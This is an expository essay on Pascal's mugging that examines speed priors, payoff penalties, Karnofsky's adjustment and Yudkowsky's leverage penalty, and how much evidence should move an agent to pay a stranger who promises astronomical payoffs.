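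The painted backdrop is easy to dismiss if the penalty is only 400 bits, but that figure assumes that the universal machine can compute quantum physics efficiently. On an ordinary computer, the known general methods take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of interacting particles. The penalty in bits is the logarithm of the number of steps, so it grows in proportion to the number of particles. For the observable universe it could be around 10^80 bits, as large as the penalty for memory. An agent with a speed prior would then have to believe that quantum mechanics only approximates some process that takes less computation.

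Schmidhuber accepts this conclusion and derives predictions from it. *The New AI* predicts that large-scale quantum computation will not work well, because it would need too many computational resources, and that apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, come from a fast pseudo-random generator that physicists could discover. Under the speed prior, the universe is also unlikely to get much older. The probability that it will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^-n, or about one in a thousand for lasting a thousand times longer. Schmidhuber makes an exception for universes whose early states are harder to compute than their later ones. These predictions give the speed prior an advantage over a rule invented only to defeat muggers, but a large quantum computer that worked as intended would be strong evidence against it.

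Schmidhuber argues that universes requiring more computing resources are less probable by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), this programmer "does not worry about computation time". In his later work, the programmer has limited resources, and an observer who doesn't know the limit should expect that computations requiring more resources are less likely to take place.

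This makes it reasonable for the probability to fall as computing time rises, but it does not explain why it should fall as fast as 1/t. If the observer applies a simplicity prior to the programmer's computing budget, budgets such as 3↑↑↑3 steps are probable enough to make expected utility diverge again. The same happens if the observer favours a speed prior but gives a simplicity prior a one per cent chance of being right.

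In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber draws an analogy with personal computers, where most of the data generated took microseconds to compute, a few files took hours, and very few took days. This is a fair description of computers whose owners pay for electricity and don't want to wait long for results, but it is weak evidence about universes unless something like those owners is responsible for them.

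Speed priors can also be defended separately, as tools for prediction. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, whereas Filan and colleagues show that both speed priors are computable, though not in polynomial time. They also prove that a predictor using S_Kt makes only about log n errors on the first n bits of a deterministic sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time. An agent therefore loses little by using this prior if its world can be computed quickly. The theorem does not establish how likely that is, and the mugger describes a world that cannot be computed quickly.

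### Penalising the payoff itself

A prior can also ignore computation and penalise the size of the payoff directly. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the essayist Gwern Branwen recommends a linear prior, under which the probability that a mugger will deliver N units of value is c/N for some constant c. Every offer then has an expected value of c, and the agent pays if c is more than the price. But each broken promise lowers c, so the agent stops paying after a limited loss, and a mugger who really can deliver could raise c by offering some proof.

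The essay rejects steeper priors because a mugger could exploit them by splitting up an offer. Suppose the probability of delivery is 1/(100N²), where N is the number of lives offered. A single offer to save a billion lives is then worth a hundred-billionth of a life in expectation, while a billion separate offers to save one life each are worth ten million lives. The agent would refuse the large offer and accept all the small ones, although both promise to save the same number of lives. This happens only if the agent judges each offer in isolation. If it recognises the small offers as parts of one plan to save a billion lives, it can give the whole plan the same low probability as the single offer.

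We still need a reason for the probability to depend on size rather than description length. Branwen suggests, as an intuition, that 3↑↑↑↑3 just happens to have a short description in our mathematical notation. It has a very long one in other languages, and perhaps the average length over all languages is 3↑↑↑↑3 itself. Taken literally, this would support the wrong prior, because a description of N bits gives a weight of 2^-N, which falls much faster than 1/N. Also, a language that cannot express 3↑↑↑↑3 briefly must lack any short way to define repeated exponentiation, so it is hard to see why it should count equally with one that has it.

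The linear prior also doesn't solve the wider problem, since the expected payoff over all possible values of N is still infinite. Robin Hanson's proposed penalty on influence lowers probability at the same rate, but he at least tries to derive that rate from how few people could affect so many others.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that we should not take expected value estimates literally. He treats an estimate of how much good an action would do as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior about the amount of good that actions usually do.

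Suppose the merits of possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate X has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the adjusted estimate is X/(1 + s²). More speculative estimates tend to have larger errors, so let s equal X. An estimate of 1 then becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so a mugger who names a bigger number makes his offer less attractive.

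Karnofsky denies that this requires an extremely low probability for any particular event, because his prior is about how good an action is compared with the alternatives. Someone might estimate that one action has a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^30 lives and that another has a 50% chance of saving one life. The first probability may be too high, but the estimate may also omit some of the second action's benefits. The person saved may go on to help others, which gives the second action its own small chance of an enormous effect.

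Spectacular estimates often shrink when people examine them, which supports the general idea but not a bell curve all the way out to 3↑↑↑3. If the tail of the distribution of merits falls in proportion to 1/N, very large values remain likely enough to make the expected merit infinite, and we cannot learn which tail is right from the record of ordinary charities. The adjustment also corrects for errors in estimation, so it has nothing to correct when an ideal agent, which makes no such errors, finds that the sum over its hypotheses diverges.

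## The leverage penalty: why great influence should be rare

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different kind of penalty in the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging*. Other readers had proposed that worlds in which very many people get hurt are improbable. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that the fate of so many people has little to do with what any random person claims he can do. Yudkowsky at first took this for another arbitrary rule against large numbers, but changed his mind when Michael Vassar, another participant, remarked that it was easy to prove. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over each other's existence, so someone who might be any one of them should think it extremely unlikely that he has such control.

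In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. An agent's leverage is the number of lives whose fate depends on its choice, and a hypothesis loses prior probability in proportion to the leverage it gives the agent. Even a universe of 3↑↑↑3 people keeps the prior probability set by its description length. The penalty lowers only the probability that the agent is the one person on whom all the others depend. So, unlike a penalty on computing time or memory, it gives no reason to doubt that distant galaxies exist.

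### The averaging argument

Suppose a universe contains N people, and the fate of each depends on the decisions of at most c people. A person's leverage is the number of people whose fates depend on that person's decisions. Each fate adds one to the leverage of at most c people, so the total leverage is at most cN and the average is at most c. An agent that is equally likely to be any of these people therefore has an expected leverage of at most c, however large N is.

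One person could still have leverage over everybody, as long as most others have little or none. If a fraction f of the population has leverage of at least X, they account for at least f × N × X arrows. Since there are at most cN arrows, f is at most c/X. For instance, if every life depends on at most two deciders, no more than one person in 500 can decide the fate of 1,000 others.

In Yudkowsky's version, c = 100. He counts someone as responsible for an outcome only if the chain of causes runs through at most 10 people's decisions, and he counts only decisions important enough that about 10 of them would determine, to within 50 per cent, how well a person's life goes. A random agent then has at most a 100/X chance of being responsible for the fate of X people. When X is 3↑↑↑3, it hardly matters whether c is 100 or a trillion.

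Without some such restriction, c could be as large as the population. You exist only because all your ancestors survived childhood, and a person who lived long enough ago may be an ancestor of everyone alive today. In a history of 3↑↑↑3 generations, the existence of an enormous number of later people could easily depend on a typical person in this way. But if that person had died young, other people would have been born instead, and later generations would probably have been about as large and happy. The argument therefore has to count only effects on the total amount of value, not on which individuals enjoy it.

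### Pigs and causal nodes

A reader of the 2007 post found a gap in Hanson's argument. The mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs instead of threatening to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 humans. If the pigs' suffering matters but the agent could not have been a pig, the agent has no reason to think it is unlikely to be the one who decides. In a universe with A agents and N creatures that matter, the average leverage can be as high as cN/A, which is enormous if A is small. Another reader observed that Hanson's argument fails "unless your ethics and anthropics use the same measure". Anthropics is the study of how to reason about one's own place among observers. For the argument to work, the agent must count the things it cares about in the same way as the things it might have been.

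Yudkowsky's later version replaces people with causal nodes. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each event and an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. In a finite graph, he argues, a random node has at most a 100/3↑↑↑3 chance of being in a unique position to affect 3↑↑↑3 others. A pig's life consists of events too, so a farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs has at least that many nodes, and the agent's chance of being at the decisive node shrinks correspondingly. The same holds if the agent cares only about paperclips.

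This closes the gap but makes the argument less appealing. It is natural to think that one might have been somebody else, but less natural to think that one might have been an event inside a pig's liver, which has no beliefs about where it is. We can treat the procedure as bookkeeping, in which the agent spreads each universe's probability evenly over its events and then discards the events that don't match its own experience. But then we need a reason to spread the probability over events rather than over observers.

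### Adding the simplicity prior

The leverage penalty is not enough by itself. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to the mugger's offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. The expected benefit is one life saved for five dollars, which is a good bargain. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent haggles by asking whether the mugger would save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny, and he agrees. The probability that he will do so is 500/3↑↑↑3, so the expected benefit is still one life, and the agent pays the penny. As with the linear prior, every offer has the same expected value, however far-fetched its story, so the agent should accept any that is cheap enough.

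The sum over all hypotheses also still diverges. A 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people adds one to the expected number of lives saved, a 1/(3↑↑↑3 + 1) chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 + 1 people adds another, and so on without end.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity prior. A hypothesis that has description length K and gives the agent leverage over N lives gets a weight of about 2^-K × 1/N. If each life is worth one unit of utility, the hypothesis contributes

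2^-K × (1/N) × N = 2^-K

to the expected utility of saving those lives. By Kraft's inequality, these contributions add up to at most one over all hypotheses, or at most c if we use the limit from the averaging argument. The penny is now badly spent. If the mugger's story takes only 100 bits to describe, his offer is worth 2^-100 lives, or about one life in 10^30.

The expected difference in value between the agent's actions converges. As a commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out, this requires the expected number of people whom the agent affects to be finite, but not the expected number of people who exist. Under the combined prior, the expected number who exist can still be infinite, because the agent may live in a vast universe where it has no influence. The agent should therefore work out how much better one action is than another under each hypothesis, then add up these differences.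 If it worked out the total value of each action first, it could end up comparing two infinite totals.

### Why de Blanc's theorem does not apply

Yudkowsky mentions de Blanc's theorem but does not check whether the combined prior meets its assumptions. The following argument is informal, not a published proof. De Blanc assumes that some computable function puts a positive lower bound on the probability of every hypothesis. Suppose the combined prior had such a function, and let g be its value for a given hypothesis. The hypothesis has weight at most 1/N, so g is at most 1/N, and N is at most 1/g. We could therefore calculate an upper limit on the agent's leverage from the text of any hypothesis.

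For any program q, we can write a hypothesis in which the world runs q and, if q halts after t steps, puts t lives under the agent's control. We could then find out whether q ever halts by calculating 1/g for this hypothesis and running q for that many steps. If q had not halted by then, it never would. But Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs halt, so the function cannot exist.

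Without such a function, the proof of divergence fails, but this does not prove convergence, which depends on the sum in the previous section. That sum is based on the assumption that an agent with leverage over N lives can gain or lose at most N units of utility. De Blanc's agents, who value their own perceptions, may not meet this condition. If such an agent assigns a utility of 3↑↑↑3 to seeing a particular picture, it can see the picture without anyone else being affected.

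### A single victim

A more familiar kind of selfishness causes similar trouble. In the discussion of *Pascal's Muggle*, a reader imagined a man who announces on television that he is an avatar of the Dark Lords of the Matrix. He says he will shut down the simulation in a few months, then give an enormous number of years of happiness to everyone who has sent him five dollars and as many years of pain to everyone who hasn't. Each viewer decides only their own fate, so nobody has unusual leverage over other people. In another version, a kidnapper with an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship threatens to leave his victim tied up on board for the 3↑↑↑3 years that the universe has left.

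The reply is to count moments of life instead of people. Each year of the victim's suffering occupies at least one node in the causal graph, so 3↑↑↑3 years require at least 3↑↑↑3 nodes. If the kidnapper is telling the truth, nearly all of the victim's life takes place on the ship, and only a tiny part comes before the decision. An agent that is equally likely to be at any moment of this life has about a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of being at a moment when it can still pay, which offsets the 3↑↑↑3 years at stake.

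One reader doubted that this reasoning extends to the moments of a single life, because people remember their earlier years and not their later ones. We do know from memory roughly where we are in our lives, but we also know from our names and faces which people we are, and the averaging argument applies before we take any of that into account. The doubt is still reasonable, because anyone who finds it meaningless to say they might have been at a different point in their own life will see counting moments as a device for getting the right answer.

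Another reply, which avoids the question, is that a ship can last 3↑↑↑3 years only if its chance of failing each year is around 1 in 3↑↑↑3. No amount of testing could establish such reliability, so perhaps the kidnapper's claim is already improbable enough. This may be true of ships built by engineers, but a simplicity prior also includes worlds with exact laws where nothing wears out, and some of these have short descriptions.

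Counting moments works only if there is a limit to how good or bad a moment can be. Otherwise the mugger could threaten a single second of pain that is 3↑↑↑3 times worse than any pain so far. One participant in the discussion thought it impossible to make a human life 3↑↑↑3 times better without making it longer, which seems right because brains are small. A larger mind could perhaps suffer more. In 2007, a reader had already asked about a giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and whether one should then expect to be a figment inside it. If such a mind needs a correspondingly large number of nodes, the node version of the penalty still applies. But this version assumes a limit on value per node, and whether that holds depends on what the agent values. An agent that cares about the square of the population violates the assumption, as it did for the speed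 prior.

### Being equally likely to be anyone

The premise that an agent might equally be anyone seems harmless in ordinary cases. One reader imagined a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people that holds a lottery, which Catherine wins. Nobody would dispute that her chance of winning was 1 in 3↑↑↑3. That day, one person in 3↑↑3 (about 7.6 trillion) poses as a lottery official and steals somebody's identity card as a prank. If an official asks Catherine for her card, she should expect to lose it, because almost all such visits are pranks. The reader concluded that only the ratio of officials to pranksters matters, and that there is no penalty for being in a special position. But the ratio is so lopsided because only one of the 3↑↑↑3 people wins, and the leverage penalty reflects the same fact.

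Another reader asked about passers-by who overhear the mugger. Since they have no leverage, they might be free to believe him until one of them steps forward to help, when the probability would suddenly drop by a factor of 3↑↑↑3. The averaging argument does not imply this absurd result. If ten people are in the street, at most ten out of 3↑↑↑3 people are watching the decision on which all the others depend. An agent is therefore almost as unlikely to be one of the bystanders as to be the person making the decision. Someone who replied to the question concluded that the leverage penalty is a special case of a penalty on locations.

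Unlike Catherine, who knows how many people live on her planet, the mugger's listener does not know that any of the 3↑↑↑3 people exist. This difference matters under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, which treats an observer's own existence as evidence for universes with more observers, in proportion to their number. The assumption would multiply a universe's weight by N, so the hypothesis would contribute 2^-K × N × (1/N) × N = 2^-K × N, and the sum would diverge again. A good reply, which does not depend on payoffs, is that weights of 2^-K × N have an infinite sum under a simplicity prior, so no agent could use them as probabilities.

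The mugger could also promise that his victims will know they are powerless. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* argued that the listener, who has no such knowledge, must then be the decider if the mugger is telling the truth, so Solomonoff's prior applies no further penalty. The averaging argument does apply one, because if the mugger is telling the truth, only one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 has the experience of receiving his offer. The reader was right that this means changing Solomonoff's method. Another commenter added that anyone using the changed method would have to accept Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, by which we can infer from our early place in human history that vastly more people are unlikely to come after us. Someone who rejects the doomsday argument would need to explain why similar reasoning is sound against the mugger.

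Description length does not avoid these disputes, because the averaging argument needs every location to get an equal share of the weight, and some locations have much shorter descriptions than others. As one reader noticed, picking out one of N people takes about log₂ N bits, and a penalty of that many bits multiplies the weight by 1/N. But this holds only for unremarkable people. "The person holding the button" is a short description even on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people, so a prior based on the shortest description of the agent's location would hardly penalise the person with the most leverage.

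### Worlds in which everyone has leverage

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that a leverage penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to come up with scenarios that would undermine it. In one scenario from the same discussion, a Matrix Lord runs a huge number of simulations of human civilisation, one after another, and makes an offer to a few people in each. For five dollars, he will stop one dust speck from entering one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one node in a billion is in a position to accept such an offer, so the agent isn't especially unlikely to be one of them.

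The story is inconsistent if every refusal leads to a separate speck, because a simulation late in the series would receive specks from a googolplex of earlier refusals, far more than the eyes of an ordinary population could hold. The objection is harder to answer if all the offers concern the same specks and a single acceptance would protect the next googolplex simulations. If nobody ever accepts, each person who refuses could have spared a googolplex people by accepting. Every speck then depends on a googolplex deciders, so c is enormous and the limit on average leverage no longer helps.

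If even one person in a trillion accepted, somebody would almost certainly have protected any given simulation already, so one more acceptance would make no difference. But a short program can describe a world in which everyone refuses. In that case, the agent could divide the credit for preventing a speck among all the people who could have prevented it. This would restore the limit, but it is an extra rule for assigning credit and does not follow from the agent being equally likely to be anyone.

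The averaging argument also fails if the population is infinite. The first person could decide the fate of the first 3↑↑↑3 people, the second person the fate of the next 3↑↑↑3, and so on. Each life would depend on only one person's decision, yet everyone would have enormous leverage. Yudkowsky replied that if problems arise only with infinity, infinity may be their cause.

### A principle or a patch

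Yudkowsky gives a second argument for the penalty that doesn't involve counting. In one of his dialogues with the mugger, he says he must give the offer a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3, since he isn't handing over the five dollars. This infers a belief from a refusal, and anyone could use it to justify whatever probability they found convenient. Some readers judged the whole proposal by this argument. One called the proposal a patch for two theories that don't work together. Another argued that we may adjust a utility function if it leads to actions we don't want, because it is meant to express our preferences, but that probabilities should describe the world and we shouldn't change them to fix a problem with a sum.

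The averaging argument avoids this criticism because it counts how many lives can depend on how many people, and it would be just as valid for someone who cared about none of those lives. It also determines how fast the probability should fall. Counting arrows gives 1/N, which leaves the mugger's offer with a small positive value that evidence can increase. A rule made up to protect five dollars could just as well use 1/N² or declare the offer impossible.

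It matters in practice whether the penalty has a good justification because, as with the speed prior, the penalty doesn't protect an agent that gives the ordinary simplicity prior even a small chance of being right. To be protected, the agent has to regard the unpenalised prior as a mistake in reasoning, much as it would be a mistake for everyone on Catherine's planet to expect to win the lottery.

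## What a leverage penalty does when strong evidence arrives

In practice, a prior of one in a googolplex is hard to tell apart from zero. *Pascal's Muggle* is named after the kind of person such a prior can produce (in the Harry Potter novels, a Muggle is a person without magic). In its example, a shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The listener refuses because she thinks the chance that her choice affects so many people is about one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes with galaxies in them. A gap opens in the sky and shows him at a console with a green button that will save the googolplex people. People scream in the next street, so others can evidently see it too.

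She still refuses. She would need about 3.3 googols of bits of evidence to overcome her prior, and no human experience contains that much. A longer demonstration wouldn't help, because the chance that all her neurons rearranged themselves at random and produced the same experience is greater than one in a googolplex. She is willing to believe the stranger is a Matrix Lord, but nothing he does could persuade her that he will save a googolplex people if she pays.

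The same prior that leads us to dismiss muggers can interfere with science. In Yudkowsky's second story, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy (the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion) and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. Her colleague works out that if the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so people alive today would have influence over a googolplex lives. He therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

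The physicist wonders whether her actions might have no net effect on that future. But only about 100 billion people have ever lived, and her colleague estimates that each of them must have at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over the future. A ten-trillionth of a googolplex is 10 to the power of (a googol minus 13), which is no easier to believe than the full googolplex.

The colleague seems to draw the wrong conclusion even from his own prior. If the penalty comes from the averaging argument, it applies to being in a position of great influence, not to the laws of physics. He could accept the equations and conclude that something, such as a war or an engineering limit, will stop the googolplex people from existing. Such an obstacle is far more likely than simple equations fitting petabytes of data by coincidence. But it would be strange for a theory of dark energy to make him almost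 certain that humanity has no vast future.

### Influence on the scale of the visible universe

The penalty causes no such trouble with numbers like 10^80. Yudkowsky supposes that there are no aliens and that our descendants turn the galaxies within reach into about 10^80 centuries of life, a rough figure he borrows from the number of atoms. About 10^11 humans have lived on Earth, each for at most about a century. If they decide the fate of everyone who comes later, only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries carry this influence. Yudkowsky allows another factor of ten because a fate may depend on up to ten such decisions, which gives a prior probability of about 10^-68 of having such influence.

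Since 2^226 is about 10^68, it takes 226 bits of evidence to offset this prior. Our eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, so 226 bits arrive in under a quarter of a millisecond. They are evidence of being an early human only if they are more probable for an early human than for anyone else. That condition holds here, because almost none of the 10^80 centuries belong to creatures with organic bodies on Earth. The sight of an ordinary room picks out about 10^11 centuries from 10^80, which is a likelihood ratio of about 10^69.

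Being an unusually influential human adds little to the improbability. Suppose 10,000 people do the work that saves humanity from extinction. They are one in ten million of all the people who have lived, so believing that one is among them takes only about 23 more bits of evidence. Yudkowsky rejects the objection that most people who think they are this important are deluded, because the same reasoning would make us doubt something far more improbable, that we live on Earth at all. He also warns that a person who dismisses every new piece of evidence as another delusion can't overcome even a prior of one in a million.

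The evidence would be weaker if later civilisations simulated their ancestors. If 10^20 simulated people experience looking around this room for every real person who does, the observer's expected influence is about 10^20 times smaller, but it may still be very large because 10^80 centuries are at stake. Yudkowsky adds that the leverage penalty gives us no reason to believe in such simulations when the stakes are this small.

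### The most evidence a life can supply

To find an upper limit on evidence, *Pascal's Muggle* assumes a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. Yudkowsky concludes that the likelihood ratio could be no greater than 10^(10^26) "at the absurdly most". His assumptions actually give a much lower limit. A century has about 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, so the senses deliver about 3.16 × 10^15 bits. A bit with a 10^-12 chance of being wrong can favour one hypothesis over another by at most about 10^12 to 1. Multiplying these ratios together gives

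(10^12)^(3.16 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(3.8 × 10^16).

Either limit allows enough evidence to offset a prior of 1/10^80, but far too little to offset a prior of one over a googolplex, or 1/10^(10^100). The number 3↑↑4 is about 10^(3.6 × 10^12), so evidence arriving at the maximum rate could offset a prior of 1/(3↑↑4) in about three and a half days, but offsetting a prior of 1/(3↑↑5) would take longer than any lifetime.

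Real evidence falls far short of this rate because a single cause, such as a dream or a drug, can falsify all the bits at once. If one person in 10^20 hallucinates a burning sky in detail, then seeing one can't favour the stranger's story by more than about 10^20 to 1, however long it lasts. Yudkowsky expects that Boltzmann brains (minds that form by chance from randomly moving matter, with false memories) would also become a more likely explanation well before the limit.

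The stranger's claim, if true, makes the problem worse, because the universe then contains at least a googolplex people, and some of them will hallucinate a scene like this one. If one in 10^20 does, then 10 to the power of (a googol minus 20) people only think they are facing this decision, and one person really is. If the stranger promises to save more people, the number of hallucinations increases in proportion.

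One reader objected that Yudkowsky was treating bits of data as bits of evidence. An agent can, without violating probability theory, assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to a single observation, such as blue fire in the sky. Seeing blue fire would then give the agent all the evidence it needs. The objection is mathematically correct, but the agent would have to be almost perfectly certain in advance that it will never dream or hallucinate blue fire. Another reader replied that nobody has grounds to trust their senses that much.

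An agent with a simplicity prior can't be so certain anyway. Its hypotheses include a program that generates everything the agent has seen so far, followed by a burning sky, in a universe with nobody else in it. Even if this program is 10^20 bits long, its weight of 2^-(10^20) is vastly greater than 1/3↑↑↑3. The leverage penalty hardly reduces this weight, because the program's universe is so small.

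A third reader argued that if a lifetime of evidence cannot raise a probability from 1/3↑↑↑3 to an ordinary level, it cannot lower an ordinary probability that far either, so the agent seems to have no basis for its confidence. But a very low probability doesn't always require evidence. For example, Catherine has a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of winning her planet's lottery. The objection is stronger against the averaging argument itself, since nobody has enough evidence to be that sure the argument is sound.

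### Paying in proportion to the evidence

Yudkowsky noticed that an agent who applies a leverage penalty may pay the stranger without believing him. In another version of the dialogue, the stranger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, and the listener gives this a prior probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. She then sees the sky open, which that morning she would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance, so she multiplies her prior by at least a billion. A factor of a billion raises the probability to 10^9/3↑↑↑3, which is still negligible, but multiplying it by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars. She therefore gives him the money, even though she tells him he is almost certainly lying.

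The general rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let L be the agent's leverage and E the evidence. Before the agent sees any evidence, its expected leverage is at most c, the limit from the averaging argument. This expectation is a weighted average over the cases in which the agent observes E and those in which it doesn't:

P(E) × (expected L given E) + P(not E) × (expected L given not E) ≤ c.

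Leverage can't be negative, so we can drop the second term, which leaves

expected L given E ≤ c/P(E).

The number of lives the stranger promises does not appear in this formula, so he can raise the limit only by showing the agent something more improbable. The early humans' leverage also satisfies the rule. The chance that a random century of life belongs to one of them is 10^11/10^80, or 10^-69, so their expected leverage can be at most c × 10^69. Dividing the 10^80 centuries equally among them gives 10^69 each, which is within the limit.

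Today's evidence E can multiply the influence an agent expected to have this morning by at most 1/P(E), where P(E) is the probability the agent gave E this morning. The limit is much less informative if E includes everything the agent has ever experienced, because the probability of that exact series of experiences is tiny, which makes 1/P(E) huge. Improbable evidence also doesn't always increase influence. Any particular sequence of 20 coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, but seeing it does not make the observer a million times more influential.

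Paying makes more sense if we consider everyone who has the listener's experience. Suppose a universe contains N people whose lives depend on one decision, and a fraction P(E) of them see what the listener sees, nearly all in hallucinations. If everyone who sees it pays, they make N × P(E) payments and save N lives, or 1/P(E) lives per payment. When P(E) is one in a billion, each five-dollar payment saves a billion lives on average. Each person who pays should expect to achieve nothing, but it is still a good policy for all of them to pay.

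The same arithmetic applies to Catherine when someone claiming to be a lottery official asks for her identity card. Her planet has one prankster for every 3↑↑3 people, or 3↑↑↑3/3↑↑3 pranksters in all, and only one real official. The reader who invented her pointed out that she should keep the card if the prize is worth 3↑↑3 times as much as the card, but a prize worth 3↑↑↑3 times as much might justify the risk. In that case, handing over the card has an expected value of 3↑↑3 cards, which is one card divided by the probability of such a visit.

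Yudkowsky's figure of a billion lives leaves out the complexity penalty. If the stranger's story takes 100 bits to describe, the expected number of lives saved is 2^-100 × 10^9, or about 10^-21, and the listener should keep her money. The evidence must supply roughly as many bits as the story takes to describe before a payment saves one life on average. People dream and hallucinate too often for a vision in the sky to supply 100 bits. The stranger also offers to rearrange the planets and wait for observatories to confirm it, which might give the listener a better reason to pay the five dollars.

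A leverage penalty makes ordinary doubts about the stranger matter again. Readers asked why someone who can tear open the sky would need five dollars, and why we should trust a person who would let so many people die if he didn't get it. Without the penalty, 3↑↑↑3 outweighs all such doubts. With the penalty, an expected billion lives falls to a thousand if only one such being in a million would keep his word.

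### What the listener believes

Yudkowsky thought this reasoning was less foolish than the Muggle's, because the listener at least responds to the burning sky, but he found it suspicious and "overly clever". He was nervous that she would pay five dollars while putting the chance that it did any good at about 10^9/3↑↑↑3. If offered a bet, she would stake everything she owns against a penny that the stranger was lying.

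One reader suggested a less peculiar reason to pay. Perhaps the stranger is exaggerating, and he can't save 3↑↑↑3 people but would save a billion. Under the leverage penalty alone, this possibility has a prior probability of about one in a billion, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion makes it about as likely as not. The listener would then believe that her money might do some good. This reasoning assumes that people who make impossible promises sometimes keep smaller ones.

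Another odd consequence is that other people may be entitled to believe the stranger when the listener isn't. Suppose the 3↑↑↑3 people whose lives are at stake can watch the alley on a screen. If the story is true, there is nothing unusual about being one of them, so they can reasonably believe what they see. The listener sees the same robes and the same sky but must conclude that she is probably hallucinating. They can't persuade her by sending a message, because she might be hallucinating that too. Passers-by in the alley aren't entitled to believe the stranger either, since the leverage penalty applies to them almost as strongly as it does to the listener.

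A reader similarly complained that an agent judging hypothetical offers might advise somebody else to accept an offer that it would refuse in the same situation, which seems to violate a basic principle of rationality. The lottery example suggests that such differences can be reasonable. Everyone else can believe the announcement that Catherine has won, because somebody had to win. But Catherine should wonder whether she is dreaming when she hears her own name, since far more people on such a planet dream of winning than win.

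Even the absence of an experience might seem to be overwhelming evidence of influence. One commenter imagined a universe in which people build computers of unlimited power and simulate an arbitrarily large number of happy beings, each of whom sees a sign floating before its eyes saying it is in a simulation. We see no such sign, so if we live in that universe, we must be among the few who aren't simulated. Yudkowsky first defended the vast update this implies. The commenter answered that almost any action would then have a cosmically large expected payoff, because the agent gives some probability to such universes. Yudkowsky conceded that this sounded like a problem.

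One possible answer uses the rule c/P(E). Most universes contain no signs of this kind, so the probability of not seeing one is close to 1. Not seeing one therefore can't raise expected influence much above c. We can infer from the missing sign who we would be in the commenter's universe, but not having one is also strong evidence that we aren't there, because almost everyone there has a sign. Yudkowsky suggested this possibility and noted its resemblance to the doomsday argument. Like the physicist's colleague, the agent becomes nearly certain that its civilisation won't create such an enormous population.

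### Revising the prior after a shock

Yudkowsky would prefer to refuse the stranger's first request, then reconsider if the sky opened. He would suspect that he had been wrong to choose a prior as low as 1/3↑↑↑3, ask the stranger to explain the mistake, pay the five dollars, and offer another twenty for some further requests.

An ideal reasoner doesn't have this option. It has already worked out how it would respond to every possible observation, so it gains nothing from seeing evidence that it couldn't gain by imagining it. The stranger in *Pascal's Muggle* uses this to demand payment at once. He argues that no evidence can have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), so if Yudkowsky would take the story seriously after the sky opened, Yudkowsky must already give it a probability of at least about 10^-(10^26). He argues that multiplying this probability by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives more than enough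 reason to pay.

Yudkowsky replies that he has limited computing power and can't see everything his beliefs imply. He might give a mathematical statement a probability of 50 per cent, then see a lemma that appears to prove it and think it 90 per cent likely that the lemma and the statement are both true. Two claims can't be more probable together than one of them is alone, so his first estimate was too low, and he raises it. Similarly, his prior for the stranger's story is only an estimate of what an ideal reasoner would believe. Shocking evidence would be a reason to reconsider that estimate, but the stranger has to produce it and can't just ask him to imagine it.

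This is good advice in ordinary cases. Suppose someone writes down a hypothesis in advance, gives it a probability of 10^-100, and then sees evidence that favours it by 10^10 to 1. Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 10^-90. Yudkowsky would instead question both the strength of the evidence and the original estimate. The chance of getting such strong evidence for a false hypothesis is at most one in ten billion, so a well-calibrated agent that tests one hypothesis a day would expect to wait about ten billion days for it. A mistake in the reasoning that led to 10^-100 is much more likely.

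It is less clear how this applies to a leverage penalty. We can easily misjudge how complicated a story is, but the factor of 1/3↑↑↑3 comes from counting how many people can decide the fate of so many others, and a hole in the sky doesn't change the count. The hole might be evidence against one of the assumptions, such as that the population is finite. But if the agent drops the penalty, its expected utility diverges again, and hypotheses about 3↑↑↑↑3 people soon outweigh the stranger's offer. Yudkowsky does not explain how to revise one probability without disturbing the others, and he acknowledged in the discussion that the idea was very underspecified.

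Another difficulty is that an agent may not want to revise its prior in this way. Before the sky opens, it thinks the stranger's story is almost impossible and a hallucination merely unlikely. It should therefore expect that if such a sight ever persuades it, it will have been fooled. One commenter asked why an agent that can modify itself wouldn't commit in advance to treating any such event as a hallucination, which would turn it into a Muggle.

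### Paying because the stranger has no reason to lie

A 2017 reply to Yudkowsky also recommends refusing at first and paying after the sky opens, but it doesn't use a leverage penalty. It argues that the agent should consider how its policy affects the offers it gets. Muggers carry guns because people hand over their money to someone with a gun, and they would carry bananas if people paid anyone who pointed one at them. Likewise, a person who pays because a stranger names a large number will meet more people who make up large numbers. This danger disappears once the sky opens, because a swindler can't produce such a display for less than five dollars, and someone who can produce it has easier ways to get money.

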